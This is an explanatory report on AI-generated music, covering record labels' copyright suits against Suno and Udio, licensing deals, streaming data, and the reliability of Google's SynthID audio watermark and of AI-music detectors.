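The labels filed second lawsuits against Udio and Suno because judges refused to let them add tens of thousands of songs to the first ones. In New York, Sony sued Udio again on 20 July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*. In Boston, Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

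The number of songs matters because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful:

- First Suno case: 560 × $150,000 = $84 million
- Second Suno case: 60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.0 billion
- Second Udio case: 30,117 × $150,000 ≈ $4.5 billion

These figures are maximums. At the normal minimum of $750 a work, damages in the second Suno case would be about $45 million. Even so, the larger cases give the labels much more bargaining power in any settlement talks.

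The labels also accuse both start-ups of "stream-ripping", or bypassing YouTube's protections to download music. A judge let Sony's claim against Udio go ahead in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Suno admitted in September that it had obtained YouTube audio with a download tool, but disputed the labels' right to sue over it. Complete Music Update (2026) explained that the claim could weaken a fair-use defence if the labels can show that Suno started with pirated copies. The same claim would be hard to use against Google, which owns YouTube.

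Sony is also using its rivals' licensing deals against Udio's fair-use defence, according to The Next Web's *Sony sued Udio again over 30,000 songs*, and the same argument could apply to Google. If other labels can sell AI licences, Sony can argue that training without one harms the market for its recordings by depriving it of a fee. Every new licence would then make it harder for Google to claim that its own unlicensed training did no harm.

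The labels' argument about lost licensing fees can be circular, since a label is owed a fee only if the law requires a licence. The California judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both rejected authors' claims of lost licensing fees. The labels' other argument, that AI songs compete with the recordings used to train the model, doesn't have this problem.

On 30 October, Suno asked the Boston court to pause the second case until the judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The motions that could decide the first case are due by 22 June 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. The ruling will probably change the balance of power in licensing talks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. If Suno wins, Google and other developers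 will have less reason to pay for licences.

### What a licensed service allows, and who gets paid

Suno released its first licensed models, v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models the same day. It named Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe as partners. It had also capped the number of songs subscribers can download each month and committed to watermarking its audio. Udio stopped downloads altogether when it settled with Universal in October 2025. Download limits keep AI songs from spreading to streaming services, where they would compete with the labels' own music.

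Licences can also let users do more. ElevenLabs (2026) announced a deal with Universal for a service that will let fans remix, mash up and make new versions of songs by artists who agree to take part. Gemini app users can download what they make, but Google's filters are meant to stop them from reworking existing songs in this way. A fan would need the licensed service to hear a favourite singer's hit as a bossa nova, though Lyria is the better choice for making background music for a video.

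Suno has licenses from only some rights holders. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said v6 was trained from scratch on partners' music and data about which of two songs users preferred, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Those two labels dispute this in their second suit, arguing that Suno found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

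If Brody is right, Google can't easily argue that a good music generator needs every major label's catalogue. Suno v6 beats Lyria 3.5 in Artificial Analysis' blind votes, apparently without using music from the two largest record companies.

The money from these licences goes first to the companies that sign them. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, described the Suno deal as the start of a growing income stream for artists and songwriters, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* reported that Kyncl expects AI licences to add materially to Warner's subscription revenue in the financial year that began on 1 October 2026. His forecast doesn't show how much an individual musician will receive.

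The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner in June. It claims they licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, in breach of a collective agreement, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. A licence from a label therefore resolves only part of the complaint about unpaid training.

### Has any label licensed Lyria?

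No record company appears to have announced an agreement that covers Lyria's training. Google refers to "partner agreements" but hasn't named one, as the independent musicians pointed out in their lawsuit.

Three known deals come close. Universal and Warner worked with YouTube on the 2023 version of Dream Track, which imitated singers. Universal's 2025 contract with YouTube covers generative AI in some way, but Grainge spoke of protection for artists, not permission to train. Believe began offering Google's Flow Music to its artists in 2026.

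Believe works with both Google and Suno. Its agreement with Suno, announced in September, was a licensing deal, while its earlier announcement with Google covered giving musicians access to tools and collecting their feedback. A private licence for Lyria could still exist, but Suno publicised its partners' names as soon as it had them, and Google would have had strong reason to do the same.

### Has AI music cost musicians money?

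AI songs seem to have taken very little of the major labels' streaming income so far. Nobody has published a measurement of Lyria's own effect.

The most detailed figures come from an investor call Universal held in March. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the ten most prominent AI acts of 2025 ranked between about 7,000th and 92,000th in the world. Together they had less than 0.015% of the streams of the top 50,000 artists in the United States. He put genuine listening to all AI music at less than 0.5%.

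Figures from the streaming service Deezer point the same way. AI tracks make up between 1% and 3% of listening there, Constantin reported, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the listening figure includes the fraud, genuine listening would be:

1% to 3% × 15% ≈ 0.15% to 0.45%

Universal had a reason to reassure its investors, and it has protection that many musicians lack. Nash said its contracts require streaming services to exclude purely AI-generated music when calculating its artists' share of royalties. An independent musician without such a clause could lose income to AI songs even if Universal loses none.

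The low figures are also awkward for Universal in court, where it argues that AI music harms the market for its recordings. Suno could quote Nash's statement that Universal sees "no indication" of a material effect on its revenue. Universal could answer that its contracts prevent the harm, or that the harm is still to come.

Universal's consumer research has a similar problem. In its survey of 28,000 people in 13 countries, 69% of music streamers weren't interested in AI artists and 11% were. Nash also reported interest in uses such as personalised playlists and remixes. But Complete Music Update noticed that those results came only from the 8,988 people who had said they were open to AI in music. The most popular use, personalised playlists or music, appealed to 35% of that group, or about 11% of everyone surveyed. Universal hadn't published its questions or method.

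People's stated opinions of AI artists may not predict how they use music generators. By March, Suno had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual revenue, according to Complete Music Update. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to musicians, but some probably came from people who enjoy making songs and still pay for a streaming service.

Streaming data also doesn't cover the work that Lyria seems most likely to replace. If a composer loses a podcast commission to an eight-cent song, the loss doesn't appear in Universal's or Deezer's figures. Measuring it would require data on fees and commissions for advertising, games and online video from before and after these tools became common.

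## What can the SynthID watermark prove about a song?

A SynthID watermark in a song is strong evidence that AI from Google, or from another company that uses the technology, made or edited at least part of the recording. It doesn't show how large that part was or who wrote the song. A missing watermark proves much less. The song could come from Suno, which doesn't use SynthID, or from Lyria, if later changes to the file destroyed the watermark.

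### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a signal that software adds to a recording, too faint for people to hear but regular enough for other software to find. An older method, spread spectrum, shows the principle. The software adds a long, secret pattern of tiny ups and downs to the samples that make up the sound. A detector then multiplies the recording by the same pattern, sample by sample, and averages the results. The positive and negative products nearly cancel out if the music is unmarked, but if it contains the pattern, the pattern matches itself and the average settles near the pattern's strength.

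Suppose the pattern is one-hundredth as strong as the music. Chance makes the average wobble by about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so the detector can score a recording by comparing the pattern with that wobble:

score = 0.01 × √N

- 1 second (44,100 samples): 0.01 × 210 = 2.1
- 30 seconds (1,323,000 samples): 0.01 × 1,150 = 11.5

An unmarked recording would reach a score of 2.1 by chance about once in 56 tries, but it would practically never reach 11.5. The calculation treats audio samples as independent, which they aren't in music, so a real detector needs more audio or extra processing. Still, it shows why a full track is easier to check than a one-second clip.

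The developer must choose the score at which the detector reports a watermark. A low threshold catches more damaged watermarks but raises more false alarms. A stronger watermark would help with both problems, but listeners might start to hear it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes this trade-off and adds a third factor, the amount of information the watermark carries.

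Newer systems use neural networks, which learn from many recordings where to hide a mark and how to find it again. During training, developers can distort the marked audio so that the networks learn to handle distortion. Serra and colleagues place SynthID among these newer systems.

### What Google has published about SynthID

Google has put SynthID in Lyria's output since the first model. Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an older page about the technology, describes three steps for audio:

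1. The software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in a sound change over time.
2. It adds the watermark to the picture.
3. It converts the picture back into sound, using properties of the audio to keep the mark inaudible.

Google DeepMind doesn't name those properties. One likely candidate is masking, in which a loud sound stops people from noticing a quieter one at a similar frequency. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, a help page from a speech and music company that adopted SynthID in 2026, says its watermark is hidden this way.

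The Lyria 3 model card lists watermarking as a "product-level" safeguard. This suggests that Google adds the mark after Lyria finishes a track, though the card doesn't state this directly.

Google DeepMind says the watermark survives many common changes, including added noise, MP3 compression, and speeding up or slowing down the track. Songs often go through these changes when people share them. But the company gives no measurements, so nobody outside it knows how much noise or how low an MP3 quality the watermark can withstand.

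The nearest published figure is for images. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a Google DeepMind paper in which a version of the image watermark was detected in 99.72% of altered images, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. Sound and images are damaged in different ways, so this result can't replace a test on songs.

Google hasn't published the audio detector's error rates, the shortest clip it can handle, or what the mark records besides the company it came from. For comparison, Meta's AudioSeal watermark carries 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion serial numbers but not for a prompt or a list of credits. A serial number could let a company trace a song to an account, but Google hasn't said that SynthID contains one.

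Songs are a small part of what Google marks. By 19 May 2026, according to Rijo, it had watermarked 60,000 years of audio. Even if every one of Lyria 3's first 150 million songs had lasted three minutes, they would add up to:

150,000,000 songs × 3 minutes ≈ 860 years

That is less than 1.5% of the total. Most of the rest is probably speech.

### Checking a song in the Gemini app

Google added audio checks to the Gemini app on the day it launched Lyria 3. A signed-in user uploads one file and asks something like "Is this AI-generated?" The file can be up to 100 MB and must be shorter than an hour, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Each user gets about ten audio checks in 24 hours, for up to three hours of audio in total.

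Gemini then looks for SynthID and uses "its own reasoning" to write an answer, according to Yawili and Hamed Torres's launch post. The answer can therefore combine two kinds of evidence that deserve very different levels of trust.

The watermark check looks only for a signal that Google adds to the audio Lyria generates, so a human recording should almost never contain it, even if the singer sounds artificial. Google can measure the check's error rate by running it on files of known origin, but hasn't published the results for audio.

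Gemini's reasoning is a general AI model's assessment of a file, and Google doesn't explain what that assessment is based on. PPC Land, a marketing news site, suggested that Gemini could recognise AI content from how it looks or sounds when the watermark is missing or damaged. That might sometimes help, but Gemini could mistake a singer's heavy pitch correction for AI, or a polished AI ballad for human work. The assessment may also change with the wording of the question.

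ElevenLabs likewise recommends its watermark check over an older tool that analyzes the sound statistically. It warns that the older tool can raise false alarms or miss modified audio.

A user who gets a mixed answer should ask Gemini whether it found SynthID and, if so, where. Gemini can identify which part of a file contains the mark. In Google's example, the mark appears in a video's audio between 10 and 20 seconds. If Gemini found no mark, an answer that the vocals sound synthetic is only an opinion.

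Gemini also looks for Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history that some apps and devices attach. These can contain much more detail than a watermark, including the editing history, but they are easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading a file or changing its format can remove them, which is why OpenAI uses both methods.

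### What each result means

Gemini can report that it found the watermark, that it didn't, or that the result is unclear. Google's separate detector website gives only the first two results. The table shows how to read each result for four kinds of song.

| Song | Mark found | No mark found | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Lyria | The expected result | Later changes damaged the mark, or the detector missed it | Possible if the clip is very short or sparse |
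| Made by Suno | A false alarm, or someone also used a tool that adds SynthID | The expected result, even though AI made the song | No evidence that Lyria was involved |
| Recorded by humans | A false alarm, or someone edited the recording with AI | The expected result | No evidence that the musicians used AI |
| Recorded by humans, with a Lyria sample | Correct, but only for part of the song | The sample was too short, too quiet or too heavily altered | Plausible, because the AI part is small |

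The "unclear" column is partly guesswork, because Google's examples, such as too little detail or too small an edit, come from its advice on images and video. The nearest equivalents in music would be a few quiet piano notes or a brief drum sample.

Google's help page overstates what a missing SynthID mark proves. It says that if Gemini finds no mark, Google AI didn't create or edit the image or video, but further down it says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. According to Rijo, the detector website includes a warning that a clean result doesn't entirely rule out AI. OpenAI's checking tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

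An example with invented numbers shows how little a clean result can mean. Suppose a music distributor checks 100,000 songs, of which 1,000 come from Lyria, 20,000 from generators without SynthID and 79,000 from human musicians. The detector finds 95% of the Lyria songs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

- Mark found: 950 Lyria songs + 99 others = 1,049
- No mark found: 50 Lyria songs + 19,980 other AI songs + 78,921 human songs = 98,951

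About 91% of the songs with a detected mark came from Lyria. Among the songs with no detected mark, 20.2% were made by AI, compared with 21% of all the songs, so not finding one barely changes the odds that a human made the song.

The 99 false alarms include 79 human recordings, so a distributor that removed every flagged song would wrongly punish 79 musicians or bands. Google describes false alarms as very rare, but even a tiny rate can matter to a company that checks millions of songs. An artist who disputes a result should be able to offer other evidence, such as the separate tracks from a recording session.

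A correct detection can also mislead. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the detector doesn't distinguish files that AI made from files that it only edited. For example, a song that a band wrote and recorded could carry the mark because they used a Google tool to restyle one section. A mark in the vocals also doesn't show who wrote the lyrics, since users can supply their own.

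If a human song contains a Lyria sample, the detector website flags the time ranges that carry the watermark. For example, if a Lyria drum loop plays under a human singer from 0:40 to 1:10, a correct result would flag those 30 seconds but wouldn't show whether the watermark came from the drums or the voice.

The SynthID watermark is in the recording, not the composition. If a band learns a song that Lyria wrote and records it in a studio, the new recording should not contain the watermark, even though AI wrote the melody and the words. So even if a detector works perfectly, finding no watermark doesn't prove that a human wrote the song.

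Someone could also forge a watermark to make a human recording look AI-generated. Serra and colleagues note that research on audio watermarks usually considers attempts to remove a mark but not attempts to fake one. Nothing suggests that this has happened with SynthID, but the risk is another reason not to treat a detected mark as final proof in a serious dispute.

### How well do audio watermarks survive?

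Independent studies have found that audio watermarks work well on untouched files and less reliably after the audio has been altered. Serra and colleagues examined AudioSeal and Audiowmark, an older open-source program, in detail. Both were right close to 100% of the time on clean audio, but they warn that this isn't a realistic test because most music reaches listeners in compressed form.

For ordinary changes to a file, they cite a comparison by the Microsoft team that developed WavMark, another system. It measured the share of a watermark's hidden bits that the detector read incorrectly:

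- Audiowmark's error rate rose from about 3% on clean audio to about 14% after common modifications.
- WavMark's error rate was about 0.5% under similar conditions.

Random guessing gets half the bits wrong, so a detector with a 14% error rate has probably found a real mark, even if it can't recover the whole message. SynthID's users mostly need to know whether a mark is present, which is easier than recovering the message. But an average error rate of 14% can include a few files in which the mark has disappeared completely.

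Meta's researchers later found that AudioSeal detected marks more accurately than WavMark after a wider range of changes to the audio. In both comparisons, the winning system belonged to the team that ran the test. The results are useful evidence that neural watermarks can outlast older ones, but they are less useful for deciding which neural watermark is best.

A watermark is less likely to survive re-recording. When someone plays a song through a loudspeaker and records it with a microphone, the room adds echoes and noise, and the equipment changes the balance of frequencies. According to Serra and colleagues, Wen, Innuganti and their colleagues (2025) found that this could weaken or destroy the marks of all the available systems while the song still sounded the same to listeners. A phone recording of a Lyria song playing in a café might therefore show no watermark, even if nobody had tried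 to hide the song's origin.

Neural codecs, a newer form of compression, are also a serious problem. They work much like the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes them as more destructive to watermarks than filtering or ordinary compression. A neural codec learns to keep what matters in the sound, so it can easily discard a watermark designed to be inaudible. *NeuMark* (2026) warns that a watermark that survives ordinary edits won't necessarily survive a neural codec. Google's claim about MP3 compression therefore doesn't establish how well SynthID would survive one.

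Researchers have made some progress on watermarks that survive neural codecs. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested a watermark placed in a codec's compressed representation, and it survived one such codec better than AudioSeal and WavMark did. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that including well-chosen codecs in training helped a watermark survive codecs left out of training. Much of this work uses speech, though, and songs may give different results because they contain more simultaneous sounds.

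Serra and colleagues mention SynthID but assessed two other systems, and no independent test of its audio watermark appears to be public. The studies show which kinds of damage to worry about, but not SynthID's error rates. SynthID could be better or worse than the systems researchers have tested.

Outsiders can now try the detector, but its rules make a large test difficult. A researcher would have to check about 3,000 human recordings without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At Gemini's limit of ten audio checks a day, that would take about 300 days. Rijo reported that the detector website also has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organisations could apply for early access to a detection API, which might allow a large enough test if it covers audio.

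### Who can check a song, and whose marks Google can read

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It had been testing an early version with journalists, media professionals and researchers since May 2025. The website is free and accepts six audio formats, including MP3 and WAV. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, which may matter to a musician checking an unreleased song.

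Google's AI detection website requires users to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It can read marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says support for Apple's marks is coming soon. Gemini reads only Google's SynthID marks, so the website is the better choice for a song of unknown origin. The website's result also doesn't include Gemini's own assessment of the song.

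OpenAI began adding SynthID to supported audio on 31 July 2026, two months after it adopted the watermark for images. NVIDIA adopted SynthID for its Cosmos models, which generate video, so its use is less relevant to songs.

ElevenLabs matters more for music because it has a song generator, Eleven Music. The company started adding SynthID to some of its synthetic speech in June 2026 and planned to include music in July, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. But ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* warned that the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome couldn't yet read the company's watermarks. ElevenLabs wasn't on the detector website's list in October either. A song from Eleven Music could therefore contain a SynthID watermark that Google's checks don't detect.

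Suno announced in August that it would add its own watermark. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* called the details vague. Gizmodo's *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs* reported that the watermark is meant to help music platforms identify and trace Suno's songs. Streaming services may eventually have to run a separate check for each major generator, unless the companies agree on a shared standard.

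## Can AI-made songs be detected without a watermark?

Software can often detect AI-made songs without a watermark, but not reliably enough to prove how a song was made. The best AI-music classifiers are right more than 99% of the time on unaltered songs from generators they were trained to recognise. They are much less accurate on altered files and songs from unfamiliar generators. The only published research test on Lyria 3 seems to cover a single track, which two classifiers labelled as human-made.

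### The traces a decoder leaves

A music generator's decoder usually turns a latent into sound in stages, each multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that each stage leaves faint peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies.

For example, suppose one stage takes a signal with 2,000 samples a second and multiplies its rate by eight, to 16,000. The peaks appear at multiples of the original rate, up to half the new one:

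0, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 Hz

A real decoder has several stages, so its pattern is more complicated. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training music. In earlier experiments, Deezer's researchers trained the same design on different music collections and found the peaks in the same places.

Their detector looks for this pattern directly:

1. It averages the track's frequencies over time, so that the changing notes blur together and the constant peaks stand out.
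2. It subtracts a smooth baseline, which leaves mostly the peaks.
3. It keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, where the peaks are most useful.
4. A simple classifier compares the result with the patterns it has learned.

Other classifiers are neural networks that learn which patterns in a spectrogram suggest a song is AI-made. They can be very accurate, but it's harder to explain to a musician why one of them flagged a song.

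Some clues are audible. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports AI tracks with more than ten piano notes at once, guitar phrases that go beyond the fretboard, and sung syllables that mean nothing. These clues are weaker evidence, since a human producer can also program a piano part that nobody could play.

A classifier that recognises decoders can mistake human music for AI music. In *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, the independent researcher Bordovský passed a human recording through Encodec, a neural codec, and changed nothing else. A classifier then rated it 97.7% likely to be AI-generated. This was only one recording, but the result matters because neural codecs may become a common way to compress music.

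### How accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks, including human music, songs from ten AI generators, and altered versions of the AI songs. Under standard conditions, the five best detectors averaged between 99.5% and 99.8% accuracy across human and AI tracks.

The table shows how four of the detectors performed under harder conditions. The first three columns of figures give the share of AI tracks each detector missed. The last column gives the share of tracks it wrongly flagged as AI in a separate set of 8,672 human tracks, all uploaded before 2010.

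| Detector | MP3 compression | Pitch or time change | Human music remixed by AI | False alarms on unfamiliar human music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (neural network) | 0.9% | 11.3% | 0% | More than 40% |
| AST (neural network) | 24.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 12.3% | 93.6% | 36.8% | 5.6% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 63.6% | 42.1% | 39.6% | – |

The false alarms are the most worrying result. ResNet18 was nearly perfect in the standard test but wrongly flagged more than two in five of the older human recordings as AI-made. It had probably learned the sound of the human music in its training set as well as the sound of AI music.

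*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) found a similar problem in a smaller test of four public detectors. Deezer's published method wrongly flagged 2% of human-made tracks from one archive but 21% of a set of difficult human-made tracks from the web. Oh notes that Deezer runs a different detector on its own service, so neither study measures that detector's error rate.

Changing a song's speed defeats Deezer's published method because it moves the peaks. If someone plays a track 10% faster, a peak at 8,000 Hz moves to 8,800 Hz and no longer matches the pattern the detector uses. People also speed up songs for ordinary reasons, such as fitting them to a TikTok video.

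Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, found a neat solution. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every frequency by 1.1 moves the whole pattern by the same distance:

log(1.1 × f) = log(f) + log(1.1)

Their detector slides the expected pattern along this scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much someone changed the song's speed. They tested it on songs from Suno v5 and human recordings, using F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses AI songs or flags human ones. When both methods were trained on speed-altered songs, the new one scored 0.986 and the older one 0.675. But the new method's score fell to 0.279 on pitch-shifted songs, and the researchers didn't test it on compressed files.

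A detector can also wrongly flag human music if it treats ordinary studio processing as a sign of AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) therefore includes edited human music among the tracks a detector should learn not to flag.

### New generators, including Lyria 3

Detectors also go out of date. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) tested five detectors on tracks released from 2021 to 2026. All five were trained to recognise Suno v3.5 and scored above 0.98 on clean music. The AI scores rose after Suno v3.5 came out in summer 2024, then declined. AI music was becoming more common in those years, so the detectors were most likely missing songs from newer models.

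Bordovský trained a classifier on 13,503 tracks, including AI songs from twelve generators but none from Lyria. It was about 96% accurate on new tracks from the generators in its training data, but it rated a Lyria 3 track "100% human". A second classifier, built on a model pretrained on a large body of music, rated the same track 79.4% human. Bordovský describes the test as illustrative, and one track can't establish an error rate. The first classifier also misclassified a song from Suno v4, although its training data included songs from both earlier and later versions of Suno.

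The much larger MUSEBENCH collection includes music from Lyria RealTime, but that model has a different design from Lyria 3, so a detector that recognises its music might not recognise Lyria 3's.

Developers can train a detector to recognise Lyria's output if they have enough examples. ACRCloud announced in *AI Music Detection Service Improves Performance and Supports More Models* that its commercial detector could now identify Google Lyria, but gave no version number or accuracy figure.

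Another approach is to look for clues that several generators share. Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a detector in *Beyond Artifacts* that examines vocals, audio effects and musical structure. On 5,543 songs from recent generators, including Suno v5.5 and Mureka V9, its F1 score was 18.5 percentage points higher than the best existing detector they tested. Such clues may remain useful longer than decoder traces, though better generators could remove them too.

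### Why the share of AI songs matters

The same classifier can be a poor guide on one service and a good one on another. Suppose it catches 95% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a service receives 10,000 tracks and 1% are AI-made:

- AI tracks flagged: 100 × 95% = 95
- Human tracks flagged: 9,900 × 1% = 99
- Share of flagged tracks that are AI-made: 95 ÷ 194 ≈ 49%

A flag is then about as informative as a coin toss, even though the classifier sounds accurate.

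Deezer receives far more AI music than that. Its share of daily uploads was about 10% in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, as Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported for the company. With a share of 50%, the result is:

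- AI tracks flagged: 5,000 × 95% = 4,750
- Human tracks flagged: 5,000 × 1% = 50
- Share of flagged tracks that are AI-made: 4,750 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 99%

The flags are now much more trustworthy, but many mistakes remain. If Deezer received 90,000 human tracks on such a day, a 1% false alarm rate would mislabel 900 of them. Dugelay and colleagues warn that these errors can do lasting damage to a musician's income and reputation, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a service acts on it.

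Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often Deezer flags human songs by mistake. Deezer can measure its detection rate only on songs whose origin it knows, so the rate may not hold for generators the company hasn't studied. The upload figures have the same weakness because they come from Deezer's own detector.

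### What listeners can tell

In some tests, people do little better than chance at telling AI-made songs from human ones. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played volunteers and paid participants pairs of songs, one that a Suno user had shared online and one by an independent human artist. They analysed 1,232 answers from 308 people who had passed an attention check and didn't know any of the songs.

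Participants could name either song as the AI one, say that both or neither were AI-made, or say they couldn't tell. Among the answers that named one song:

- 53% were right when the researchers had paired the songs at random, which isn't significantly better than guessing.
- 66% were right when the two songs were similar in style.

Only 57% of answers named one song, so about a third of all answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, and so did people who already knew about AI music. The Suno songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to spot.

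A more famous figure comes from a survey Ipsos carried out for Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% "failed", without defining the word. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

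If passing meant getting all three right, 12.5% of people would pass by guessing at random. Only 3% of respondents passed, fewer than guessing would produce, so something about these clips probably misled them. The survey had many listeners but only three tracks, so it is weak evidence about AI music in general.

The second survey, also of 9,000 people, found that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among streaming users, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasted this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who joined in October, which showed that nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track.

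These are two different groups of people, and the second figure is very sensitive to false alarms. If someone has 500 human-made songs and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

At a false alarm rate of 1%, over 99% of people with libraries that large would have at least one human-made song flagged as AI. Only 57% had any song flagged, so Deezer's detector must have a false alarm rate well below 1% on the songs people save, if their libraries are close to that size. But the 57% could still include many people whose only "AI" song was made by humans.

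### What streaming services do

Deezer goes furthest of the four services. It labels albums that contain fully AI-generated music and keeps the tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Wendel reported that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026 and would also let users remove AI music from search results before the end of the year.

Deezer also withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, but it hasn't stopped paying for AI music altogether. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud or not streamed for six months, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

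Spotify relies more on artists' honesty. Since 11 August 2026 artists have been able to identify themselves as AI-generated, and labels are due on their profiles from mid-September (Business Standard, *Spotify to ask artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, 2026). Spotify calls these artists "AI Personas" and said it would leave their music out of its recommendations (Stereogum, *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations*, 2026). Listeners can also flag AI songs so that Spotify doesn't recommend them (Carman, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, 2026).

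YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content since 2024. It also excludes mass-produced, repetitive videos from advertising revenue, whether or not AI made them. Mixmag's *Google gives Gemini the ability to make AI-generated music* mentions that Apple Music was working to demonetise AI music, but that doesn't show it has a rule in force.

### Would any of this catch a song from Gemini?

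Someone could download a three-minute song from the Gemini app and release it on a streaming service under their own name. The service's most direct check would be to look for the SynthID watermark, but that would work only if the service had access to Google's detector and the watermark had survived.

Deezer's classifier might detect the song without the watermark. Wendel names Suno, Udio and Riffusion as generators it can detect, but doesn't mention Lyria. Deezer says it can add almost any generator if it has examples, and that it has made progress on detecting unfamiliar ones. Deezer could generate plenty of examples cheaply through Google's API, so adding Lyria should be practical.

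Disclosure rules would identify the song as AI-made only if the uploader told the truth. Spotify's label applies to fully AI-generated artists, so a human singer who releases one Lyria song among their own recordings might not count as an AI Persona.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI audio generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. The requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market by that date until 2 December to comply. Under that timetable, the requirement now covers Lyria 3 as well as newer systems.

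SynthID is the kind of marking the law calls for, but outsiders can't judge whether it is robust enough without error rates for songs. The European Commission has organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content. Under the first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several methods, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Google signed a different EU code, for general-purpose AI models, in 2025, but whether it has signed the marking code is unconfirmed.

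The marking duty applies to Google, not to the person who uploads the song, and it doesn't require streaming services to look for the mark. A separate rule requires businesses and professionals to disclose deepfakes, which include audio that imitates a real person and could pass as authentic. A birthday song with an invented singer probably wouldn't count as a deepfake, so it could reach listeners with a valid watermark and no visible label.
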